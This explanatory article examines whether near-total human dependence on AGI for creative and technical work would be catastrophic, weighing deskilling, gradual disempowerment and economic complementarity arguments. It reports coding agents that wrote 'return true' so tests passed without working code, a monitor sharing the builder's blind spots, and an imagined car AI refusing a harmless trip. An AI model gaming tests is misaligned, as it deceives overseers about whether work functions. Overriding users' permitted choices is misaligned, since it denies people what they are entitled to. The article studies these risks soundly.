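# Near-total human dependence on AGI for creative and technical work: the arguments for and against the risk

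## What near-total dependence on AI would look like

Near-total dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which people could not do, check or soon relearn most creative and technical work without AI. This work includes novels, film scores, bridges, vaccines and tax software. Fears that machines would strip workers of their skills go back at least to the factories of the late nineteenth century, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. A power loom automated only weaving, but one AI system can draft contracts, compose music and write computer code, so many professions could fall out of practice at the same time.

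People who discuss near-total dependence on AI usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as skilled people. No definition of AGI is generally accepted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the definitions by what they count as an achievement, and shows that the same system can meet one and fail another. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while the researcher François Chollet asks how efficiently a system learns new skills. The comparison with skilled people matters most for dependence. Most well-educated adults cannot design a bridge, so people would still need bridge engineers if AI only matched that level. Dependence may not require full AGI, though, because a profession could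 come to depend on a system that does that profession's work and little else.

### One piece of software, from brief to operation

A conventional software project might build a tool that gives new employees access to their company's Slack and Google Drive accounts and removes that access when they leave. A customer's complaint that former staff can still log in becomes the brief. An engineer designs the tool, programmers write the code, colleagues review it, and testers try to break it. Once the tool is running, someone gets a phone call when it fails at night. At every stage, a person knows something about why the tool is built as it is.

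In programming, people give up writing the code first, and they do so gradually. Willison (2026) summarised Dan Shapiro's description of the stages, which is modelled on the levels of driving automation. At the lowest level, AI autocompletes a programmer's lines. At the next levels, it writes unimportant snippets, then works alongside a programmer who still reads every line, then writes most of the code while the programmer reviews it full-time. After that, the person acts like a manager, settling plans with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and leaving the work to them. Nobody looks at the code at the highest level, which Shapiro called the "dark factory" after plants where robots work with the lights off.

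StrongDM, a company that sells access-management software much like the tool above, had a team on that top rung by early 2026. The team had three engineers, and its rules were that humans must not write code or review it. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) recounts a visit to the team and explains that these rules made it hard to know whether the software worked. Letting the agents write their own tests was not enough. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the agents at one point wrote "return true", which passes a test but does nothing useful.

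The engineers wrote scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a real customer would use the product, and hid them from the coding agents. Agents also built working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and several other services. Simulated users then ran thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. An AI model estimated what share of the runs would have satisfied a real user, and the engineers monitored that score. Stanford Law School points out a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the builder and the judge can miss the same fault because both are the same class of technology.

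The agents had also taken over much of the design, so people still decided what the software should do but no longer how it should do it. Willison notes that the team released one of its programs as three text files that describe its behaviour in great detail, with no code. Anyone who wants the program gives the files to a coding agent to build.

The remaining stages are writing the brief and running the finished product, which AI could hypothetically take over too. An agent that reads customers' complaints could propose the next feature, write the specification and the scenarios, and ask a person to approve them. Another could monitor the live system and repair it overnight. At first someone would read the proposals carefully, but after several hundred good ones, they would probably just sign them. The result would be end-to-end automation, in which AI does every stage of a piece of work,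 from design through creation and checking to execution, as it already does for some work.

A person may still be present when dependence is near-total. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a scale of human roles that runs from operator, through collaborator and consultant, to observer, who can only monitor. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, accepts that people will stop reading every line but wants each change to have a person who owns the decision to ship it. However, a person can own a decision without being able to judge it, and dependence threatens the ability to judge.

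Nothing technical forces a company to give AI full autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever it is capable of. But organisations may still hand control to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors, as *The AI risk repository* (2024) observes, and a firm that keeps its human reviewers has to pay them.

### Use, reliance and dependence

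Working like this does not by itself make anyone dependent. StrongDM's engineers could presumably have gone back to writing code the next morning. To see how much people depend on AI, one has to ask what would happen if it were missing or mistaken:

- Could people do the work unaided?
- Could they tell if the AI's work were wrong?
- How long would relearning take?

Someone who can do the work without AI, even slowly, is not near-totally dependent on it. An engineer who needs a week to build a tool that an agent finishes in an hour would lose a lot of convenience without the agent, but could still build the tool. Dependence is therefore a matter of unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. Performance with AI is a poor guide to this.

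Judging AI output is a separate ability from doing the work. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately if they can distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The ability to judge can outlast the ability to do the work, at least in some fields. Many readers can recognise a lifeless novel but could not write a better one. Programming may be different, but the evidence here is one argument: Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, argues that the two abilities decline together. If that holds widely, the popular plan of having AI produce work while people supervise is flawed, because the supervisors would be losing the skill they need to supervise.

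The time needed to relearn a skill matters only in relation to how long people can go without the work. Waiting a year for new screenplays would be a nuisance, but if it took even a month to train people to repair the software behind a power grid, having no one able to do it in the meantime would be a disaster.

People who make ordinary use of AI would do well on all three questions. They practise cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as people do with calculators and accountants. Reliance begins when they routinely act on the AI's output and arrange their work around it, though they could still catch its errors and cope without it. Reliance can become overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and usually unintentional. Dependence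 starts when people can no longer do the work themselves. It becomes severe when they also cannot check the AI's work and relearning the skills would take more time than they have.

*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses "dependence" more mildly, to mean that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful. It describes this dependence as usually reversible by a deliberate change of habits. Under the three questions, this would be close to reliance. In near-total dependence, people could still change their habits, but doing so would not bring the ability back soon.

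### A person, a profession and a society

Almost everyone already fails these tests for almost every skill. Most people cannot remove an appendix, could not tell a good surgeon's technique from a poor one's, and would need many years to learn. This does no great harm because there are surgeons who can. Similarly, if a single programmer can no longer write code without AI, that is a problem for the programmer, perhaps a serious one in a job interview, but not yet for society.

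A profession keeps a skill if enough of its members have it and can pass it on. Those members can be few. Only a minority of programmers could write a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions), but that is enough for the profession to produce compilers. A profession can also decay while its members still look competent. If every firm assumes that other firms are training the juniors, the skill will last only as long as the people who have it now.

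Some of the knowledge they hold is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people pass it on by practice and example. The access tool's specification might state that the system must remove a departing employee's permissions within five minutes. It would probably not include an experienced worker's sense that this sort of change tends to break the payroll system. Files can preserve the specification indefinitely, but people develop that sense by working alongside someone who already has it.

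A society becomes near-totally dependent on AI when most of its creative and technical professions fail the tests together. A country that has lost only its bridge engineers can normally hire foreign ones, or ask physicists and builders to reconstruct the subject from books. Neither option works if the foreign engineers and the physicists depend on the same AI. The loss might also be hard to notice while it was happening. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described overreliance as evolving silently, reinforcing itself, and becoming extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have built it in. That is one respondent's judgement, but it explains why some people worry about society as a whole even where each person's choice to use AI looks sensible.

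### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) writes that software engineers like him have become managers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks how he can manage work that he is forgetting how to do.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work from which the person would have learned it. The clearest parallel is with surgeons who trained after laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with a camera) became widespread and never learned to do certain operations without it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to argue that never-skilling need not be harmful, since those surgeons do not need the older method. One could object that they might need it if the camera failed, though few people would expect surgeons to master every technique their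 predecessors knew.

Deskilling and never-skilling call for different responses. Deskilling shows up as a drop from an earlier standard, and resuming practice can, at least in principle, restore the skill. Tsim and colleagues expect never-skilling to be harder to see, because a person who never had the skill has no earlier standard to fall from. A profession whose members had never learned the skill could not rely on practice alone and would need teachers.

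What a person hands over to AI matters as much as how often they do it. In a medical example from the same paper, a trainee who has already mastered the layout of a discharge summary loses nothing by letting AI format one. Handing over the clinical reasoning in the summary is different, because the trainee is still supposed to be learning it. An observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart, since both involve the same trainee and the same document.

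### Unemployment, loss of skill and loss of control

People often raise these three worries together in public argument, but they are different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats effects on the labour market, risks to human autonomy and loss of control as separate risks. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It places the weakening of critical thinking under human autonomy, where loss of skill mostly belongs.

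Job loss, loss of skill and loss of control over AI can each happen without the others. An illustrator who loses her job to an image generator can stay fully skilled by drawing every evening. An engineer can earn a good salary approving code he can no longer follow. An AI system could escape its operators' control even if every programmer were still highly skilled.

People can lose their skills even if AI behaves well. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AGI that always acts in humanity's best interests. People let it make their decisions because it decides better than they do, and they gradually lose the capacity to think and decide for themselves. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone a court has judged unable to manage them. Making AI safe and well-intentioned might even speed up this loss, since people delegate more readily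 to something they have good reason to trust.

Unemployment, loss of skill and loss of control over AI feed one another. People who lose their jobs may also lose the practice that maintained their skills, and people who cannot check an AI's work are poorly placed to notice that they have lost control of it. Some writers group all three under gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. But they are separate problems, and an argument that establishes one does not establish the others. Paying everyone a generous income, for example, would address unemployment but would not restore lost skills.

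### Three positions, and where they part

Some writers argue that near-total dependence would be a catastrophe because people would permanently lose abilities, and with them the power to correct AI or live without it. Others argue that people will remain useful partners to AI because human skill will keep adding something, so people will keep using it. A third view is that deep dependence would do little harm, because people already live well while relying on tools and expertise they could not replace themselves.

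They disagree partly about facts:

- Does AI still need people to do creative and technical work? The partnership view needs the answer to stay yes, or at least needs human involvement to stay worth its cost.
- Do people lose skills they stop practising, and does the ability to check go along with the ability to do? If checking survives, dependence is much less dangerous.
- Do newcomers still become experts when AI does the work they used to learn on? Experienced people could hide a failure here until they retire.
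- Does AI make human work less original? A society might keep its technical skills and still run short of new ideas.
- Could people rebuild lost knowledge from books, recordings and the AI systems themselves? The word "catastrophe" leans heavily on the answer being no, or not in time.
- Can people keep their abilities on purpose, by training and practice that the work no longer demands? Someone would have to pay for it, including in years when nothing goes wrong.

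They also disagree about what would count as harm. Krook holds that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, so for him a dependence that made everyone richer and safer would still be a disaster. He also presents the counterargument that if self-driving cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, it is hard to see why people should insist on driving. Someone who accepts that argument for cars and extends it to medicine and engineering could agree with every fear about lost skill and still not be very worried, provided the machines kept working.

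## The case that dependence would be a catastrophe

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, plays them music and carries their lectures to one another. The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and nobody knows how everything fits together. When a gasping sound appears in the music, listeners complain for a while and then come to hear it as part of the melody. They also get used to mouldy fruit and to the poetry machine's bad rhymes. Eventually their beds stop appearing, and the repair committee admits that the Mending Apparatus is broken too. Soon the whole system fails, and thousands of people who have never known silence die from the silence alone.

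Most of the modern fear already appears in Forster's story "The Machine Stops", though the story is not evidence that any of it would happen. People stop understanding the Machine long before it breaks, and because it mostly works, they have no reason to relearn how it works. Later writers have tried to explain why real people would let this happen.

### From the control room to civilisation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can erode the skill of industrial plant operators. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing above and below the target. When the plant is automated, the experienced operator is left watching a screen. His timing fades, and he may eventually be no better than a beginner. But he takes over only when something has gone wrong, which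 is when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

Watching is hard too, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Judging the computer's decisions is even harder, because the company installed the computer to make them better and faster than the operator can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running plants by hand, something their successors would never have done. The most reliable plants might then have to spend the most on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

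Bainbridge still expected people to keep a substantial role, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without them. With AGI, a company might see no reason to have an operator, let alone train one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the worry to civilisation as a whole in *Human Compatible* (2019). Until now each generation has had to teach the next, because knowledge was of little use unless someone had it in their head. Machines that can store knowledge and act on it would remove the practical reason for spending twenty years learning anything, and Russell thought the loss would be very hard to reverse. Humanity's loss of the ability to run its own affairs because it has delegated so much to machines is usually called enfeeblement.

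Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how enfeeblement could reinforce itself. AI makes the world faster and more complicated, and people can keep up only by relying on AI more. Eventually they have few reasons to learn anything and no longer understand how their civilisation works. AI also becomes harder to switch off. Once it runs a power grid, turning it off would threaten the electricity supply, so many people would rather leave it on.

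### A guardian with good intentions

Krook's scenario of a benevolent AGI does not depend on any breakdown. It rests on four assumptions:

- People are autonomous, and nothing could make up for losing that autonomy.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will hand over more and more decisions, until it would be irrational to decide for themselves.
- Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and will resist human ones.

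He describes the resulting choice as a catch-22. People can decide for themselves and get worse results, or defer to the AI and give up their freedom. For example, an engineer who has designed a bridge may then see an AI's design that is cheaper and safer. Insisting on her own would be vain and reckless, since other people will drive over the bridge. So she uses the AI's design, as she should, and does the same for later bridges. After ten years, she has no recent design experience with which to judge the AI's advice.

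Institutions could then make it impossible to refuse to use AGI. Krook imagines a self-driving car, programmed to prevent harm, that will not take its passenger to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. In engineering, an insurer might similarly refuse to cover any bridge designed by a person. Good statistics would support the insurer's decision, and human bridge design would end as a profession without anyone banning it.

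Krook's evidence is weaker than his argument. He points to Spotify choosing songs, dating apps choosing partners and students handing in homework written by ChatGPT. But people who let Netflix pick a film would not necessarily let it pick their career. Krook also cites a more relevant study by Kunst, which used wage and employment data from more than 160 countries and linked technological change since the 1950s to a large fall in the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers could no longer get the jobs in which they would have learned the craft. The study supports the claim that a skill can die out when the jobs do, but it provides little evidence about autonomy.

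Krook's main example of a conservatorship is the singer Britney Spears's, under which her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021. He suggests that because she took thirteen years to get free, humanity might also take a long time to regain its skills. But Spears toured and performed during those years, so she kept her skills while losing control of her life. If anything, this makes his worry worse, because people who had forgotten how to do things could not point to their work as proof that they were capable, as she could.

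### Competition, and the decision not to train

In Krook's scenario, people give up their skills because AI serves them so well. They might also be forced to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could remove people from most of the economy, culture and government even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI ever tried to seize power.

If one engineering firm lets AI design and check everything while another requires a human engineer to understand every drawing, the second firm will be slower and more expensive. It will lose contracts until it either drops the rule or closes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a firm to a clothing company that keeps its hand looms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that employers have reasons to switch to AI besides the quality of its work. A new human expert takes years to train, while another copy of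 an AI requires only computing power. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people, but they face few such obligations when they use AI.

Training may collapse even earlier. Kulveit and colleagues use the term anticipatory disinvestment for the decision to stop developing a human skill because AI will probably take over the work later. As an invented example, suppose a student would need six years and $350,000, including lost wages, to become a structural engineer, and would then earn an extra $30,000 a year for 35 years. The training would return $1,050,000, well above its cost. If she expects AI to wipe out the extra pay ten years after she qualifies, the return falls to $300,000 and she would lose money. She would be better off studying something else, even though AI cannot do the job today and she doesn't expect it to for another sixteen years.

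Firms that expect AI to do engineering work have less reason to train apprentices, just as students have less reason to study engineering. If enough of them stop, there will be too few engineers, and everyone will need AI partly because people expected it to replace engineers. A shortage would raise engineers' pay and attract students back, unless AI filled the gap first. Even then, the recovery would be slow because new students would still need six years of training.

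The engineering profession could disappear even if nobody wanted it to. Each firm might prefer that the profession survive but be unable to pay for it alone while its rivals do not. Governments could require human oversight or subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures of this kind but expect them to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that held back on its own could fall behind the others.

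### Why institutions treat people well

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for human work matters at least as much, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

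Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. On this account, states built schools and extended political rights largely because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. This matters for skills as well as rights, because a government that did not need engineers would have less reason to fund engineering schools.

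The computer scientist David Duvenaud said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A character in Forster's "The Machine Stops" makes the same point about the Machine, saying that "if it could work without us, it would let us die."

The main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to the public. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate the theory but do not test it. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. Rich democracies also look after many people who will never work again, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote and have children with jobs, so their treatment may not predict what would happen if nobody's work was worth much.

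Fixing the problem in one place can make it worse in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would deal with poverty. But people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that favour further automation. Once people have lost influence over the economy, the state and culture, they can't use their influence in one to regain it in the others. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent.

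Creative work might look healthy for most of this time. Kulveit and colleagues compare the position of human artists to that of Indigenous artists in North America, who in some ways have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. Human novelists could write more and better books than today and still have almost no effect on what most people read and believe. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its own members tended to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems created and passed to one another could keep spreading even if they ruined people.

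### The argument, premise by premise

Krook and Kulveit and colleagues write about human influence in general. Applied to creative and technical skill, their arguments combine into six premises, and people who are less worried reject different ones:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all creative and technical work. People who expect a lasting partnership with AI deny this, or say that human work will keep its value anyway.
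2. Competition leads firms, students and governments to hand the work to AI and stop paying for human skill. The partnership view denies this too, because it holds that skilled people will remain worth hiring.
3. People lose the ability to do the work and to check it, and newcomers never gain it. Some who believe in partnership reply that people will keep enough skill by directing AI.
4. People who cannot do or check the work lose their influence over AI and over the institutions that run on it. Those who think dependence would do little harm deny this, since people already control many things they could not make.
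5. People cannot recover these abilities, or the influence, in time. Those who think dependence is mostly harmless can answer that AI itself would teach them.
6. Such a loss is a catastrophe even if people stay comfortable. Anyone who thinks that a secure and pleasant life is enough will deny this.

If someone gave each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows that someone can doubt the argument and still be alarmed by it. Some versions of the catastrophe need fewer premises. For example, if AI failed suddenly, people without skills would be in trouble whether or not they had already lost political influence.

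### Four different harms

"Catastrophe" here covers several harms that would not all happen in the same circumstances. Suppose AI runs a city's waterworks and nobody in the city could take over.

The most obvious harm is helplessness when the AI becomes unavailable. A cyberattack might disable the AI that runs a city's water pumps, or its provider might go bankrupt or get into a dispute with the city's government. If the city has enough water for three days and people need three months to learn to run the pumps, the water will be gone long before they are ready. A second AI from another company would help, as long as the same attack or dispute did not stop both.

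No one in the city could check the AI's work either. The pumps might run smoothly while the AI added slightly too much of some chemical, and no one would know enough to notice. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Forster's characters have even forgotten what good music sounds like, so they no longer hear anything wrong.

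People could also lose bargaining power, even if the AI worked perfectly. Human water engineers can strike, resign, or refuse an order to cut off a neighbourhood because of how it voted, but none of this gives them leverage once the city no longer needs them.

Finally, competence may be good in itself. Krook quotes John Stuart Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree that needs to grow on all sides. On this view, people who live safely among machines they could never understand have lost something valuable, even if the machines always give them clean water. No experiment could settle this. Many people seem content not to know how their water reaches them, but they may feel differently if nobody knew.

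These harms need different remedies. A crew of fifty engineers who practised on a simulator could take over in an outage and inspect the AI's work between outages. But they would do very little for everyone else's bargaining power and would not make anyone else more competent. Showing that such a crew is affordable would therefore answer about half of the case.

### Why the AI does not have to be misaligned

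Unlike many well-known AI disaster scenarios, this one does not depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what the people it serves want. Krook's AGI is benevolent, and Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI successfully followed its instructions.

A country could lose all its engineers through decisions that each make sense on their own, even if its AI systems are honest and helpful. Suppose an engineering firm asks its AI how to cut costs. The AI recommends ending the apprenticeship scheme, which is good advice for that firm. A university sees that firms no longer hire graduates, asks its own AI which departments to close, and gets an equally sensible answer. The licensing board then asks its AI whether the exam should still require calculations by hand, since no working engineer does them. Within a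 generation the country has no engineers, though nobody asked any of the AI systems whether the country should keep some.

AI safety researchers have paid little attention to lost skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several leading AI conferences for keywords and found that only 10 of about 18,000 published in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. None dealt with deskilling, though the search would have missed papers that used other terms. They suggest several reasons for the neglect, including that companies have no commercial reason to discourage use of their products and that a fading skill is harder to detect than an offensive sentence.

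Misalignment could still make things worse. According to the page accompanying his interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some of their influence and then fail to align a powerful AI, or that an AI takes over much faster. He also concedes that he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of an enormous machine economy, which might be enough for a very comfortable life. In the short run, he expects AI to be good for the average person.

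### Would a well-aligned AI teach people again?

One could object that an aligned AI should care about more than the next task. If people would regret losing a skill, it would warn them. If they changed their minds later, it would teach them the skill again, so the loss would not be permanent. It would probably teach better than any human, since it would know the subject thoroughly and never lose patience.

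This is a strong objection to the claim that the loss would be permanent, but defenders of the catastrophe view have several replies. A warning helps only if people do not already know about the problem. The firm that ended its apprenticeships knew it would train fewer engineers, but it could not afford to keep the apprenticeships. An AI that left some of the work to its users to keep them in practice might lose them to an AI that did all of it.

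Teaching also requires practice. Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it works, and that they forget most of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. An AI could provide superb simulations, but new engineers would eventually have to make real decisions. Those decisions would at first be worse than the AI's, so somebody would have to accept worse bridges or check every bridge.

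An aligned AI might not advise people to learn skills that it already has. Krook's AGI gives people advice that leads to better lives. If a young woman asked it whether to spend eight years learning to do something it could do for her in a minute, it might honestly advise her not to, even though humanity would be better off if somebody learned.

AI could not teach the skills in the case people fear most, where a war or a technical failure has made it unavailable. People would have the lessons only if they had asked for them years earlier. So the objection is strongest for a society whose AI keeps working, which needs the skills least. There are formal models and historical cases on the separate question of how quickly people could rebuild knowledge from books and recordings.

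### Losing an ability and losing power

People can also object that losing a skill does not necessarily mean losing control over those who have it. A hospital director may be unable to perform surgery and still be in charge of the surgeons. Similarly, people who cannot design bridges might still control the AI that designs them.

A distinction in Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* sharpens the objection. "Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. When a researcher cures cancer, both she and her patients can do more. Likewise, an AI's brilliance at engineering does not in itself reduce anyone's power. Someone who cannot draw a plan but can order a bridge from an AI may get more built than any engineer in history.

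This shows that losing skills does not by itself mean losing control, so premise 4 needs its own support. The usual argument is that control depends on conditions that near-total dependence would remove. The hospital director can ask a surgeon from another hospital to review a suspicious death, and she can replace a surgeon who ignores her. If every possible reviewer and replacement relied on the same AI, she would keep her title but have no independent way to check whether anyone was carrying out her orders.

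Duvenaud's examples are kings and landowners, whose formal ownership did not guarantee lasting control. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But as Duvenaud understands the history, the aristocrats ended up only slightly poorer than before, which sounds more like a disappointment than a catastrophe. For the comparison to support the darkest predictions, people would have to lose much more to AI than the aristocrats lost to the factory owners.

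Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment that AI systems that actively seek power could cause. In domination, someone has illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, and in disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that even with power-seeking AI, the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful systems. Under near-total dependence, disenfranchisement could happen without any AI seeking it, but the people who predict this still have to show how a population that owns the machines and can vote would lose that influence.

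The case is easier to make on the grounds of domination. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales notes that one party can dominate another just by being able to control it, even if it never does. A company that alone could run a city's water supply would dominate the residents in this sense even if it never raised prices or cut anyone off. How much the residents should worry would depend on who ran the company, what the law allowed, and whether anyone else could learn to work the pumps before the water ran out.

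## The case that people will remain useful partners to AI

The argument for catastrophe fails early if skilled people stay worth hiring. Firms would then have a reason to keep training engineers, and students would have a reason to become engineers. This depends largely on complementarity, which in economics means that more or better AI raises the value of human work. (Researchers who run experiments on human-AI teams use the word for a team that beats both the person and the AI alone.)

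Economists offer four main reasons to expect that people will still have valuable work. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

### Comparative advantage

Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because time spent knitting would lose him a huge income from football. He has an absolute advantage in both activities, but slower knitters have the comparative advantage in knitting because they give up less by doing it. In the same way, people might still have work to do even if AI were better at everything.

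Suppose that in one hour an AI can make 100 designs or review 50, while a person can make one design or review two. The AI gives up two designs for each review it does, while the person gives up only half a design, so the person should review. Her two reviews save the AI 2.4 minutes, enough to make four more designs, whereas she could make only one in the hour.

The same arithmetic limits her pay. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, the AI could do the two reviews she completes in an hour for $0.40, so no employer would pay her more than $0.40 an hour. If the AI's time cost $5,000 an hour, she could earn up to $200. Comparative advantage therefore gives her work, but she can live on the pay only if AI time is scarce and expensive.

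Susskind accepts this limit. In some of his earlier models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. Other economists' more hopeful models rely on the economy continually creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. Susskind concludes that no economic law guarantees enough well-paid work for everyone.

Even an unpaid human reviewer might not be worth using if briefing her and collecting her comments takes the AI more time than she saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies work made up of a series of steps, where AI can do several neighbouring steps as one "chain". It shows that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step that people do better, because AI is already doing the steps around it. Consistent with this, existing automation shows that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does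 the neighbouring ones. A person who reviews code between a coding agent and a testing agent could therefore lose that step to AI even if she does it better.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits the whole output however well the other tasks are done. The economist Michael Kremer captured this idea in his O-ring production function, which he named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The qualities of the tasks multiply:

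output = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

Here each q is the share of the product's value that survives that task, so one task done at zero quality ruins everything. Ten tasks at quality 0.9 give an output of only 0.35. Now suppose AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them at 0.99:

| | The nine other tasks | The person's task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| AI does nine tasks | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
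| The person also improves | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| AI does all ten tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a perfect product is worth $1 million, raising the quality of the person's work from 0.90 to 0.95 would have added about $19,000 before the AI arrived. Afterwards it adds about $46,000, because her work is no longer wasted on a product that other people have spoiled.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that a worker can use the time AI frees to do her remaining tasks better. In their model, workers' income can rise as AI takes over part of the work. They criticise the popular indices that score a job by the share of its tasks AI could do. Such an index might rate a job as 90% exposed to AI just as its last human task became more valuable. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *O-Ring Automation* (2026), cites the paper as a further reason to think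 that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

But the income gain depends on automation being partial. Once AI can do the tenth task at 0.99, the firm gains about $37,000 by replacing a person who does it at 0.95, and it also saves her salary. If the other nine tasks were still at 0.90, the same replacement would gain the firm only about $15,000. Good AI elsewhere in the process therefore makes the last person more valuable and also increases the reward for automating her task. Her high pay could be temporary, and it might even attract investment in the AI that replaces her.

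### Judgment about what is wanted

The last task left to people may be one that AI cannot take over, such as deciding what people want. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction (working out what will happen) from judgment (working out how much each outcome matters). Suppose a publisher has two possible covers for a novel. If nobody can predict who will buy which version, it hardly matters whether the publisher prefers teenage readers or their parents. Once AI can predict that one cover will attract teenagers and the other their parents, someone has to choose between the two groups. In this case, better prediction makes judgment more useful.

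*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by the three economists on how judgment can gain value in some tasks and lose it in others. Judgment can lose value by becoming predictable. After watching the publisher choose a thousand covers, an AI might predict her next choice, and she might agree with it so often that asking her became a formality.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes steering AI and coping with situations where nobody can estimate the odds among the remaining human advantages. It regards these advantages as precarious, and the second as "strictly provisional". It also warns that people who set their goals with AI's help could gradually adopt aims that came from the AI. A publisher, for example, might still choose every cover, but from an AI's shortlist and using an AI's sales advice.

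Human judgment would be hard to eliminate completely, because an AI that serves people has to find out what they want. But customers can supply that information without anyone paying them.

### When automation raises the skill a job needs

Automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly their simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that requires training. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell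 from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that experts can do everything less expert workers can, but not the reverse, and that each worker in a job must do all the tasks that have not been automated. If automation removes the hardest task, more people qualify for what remains, and the extra competition lowers pay. If it removes the easy tasks, the job consists mostly of hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

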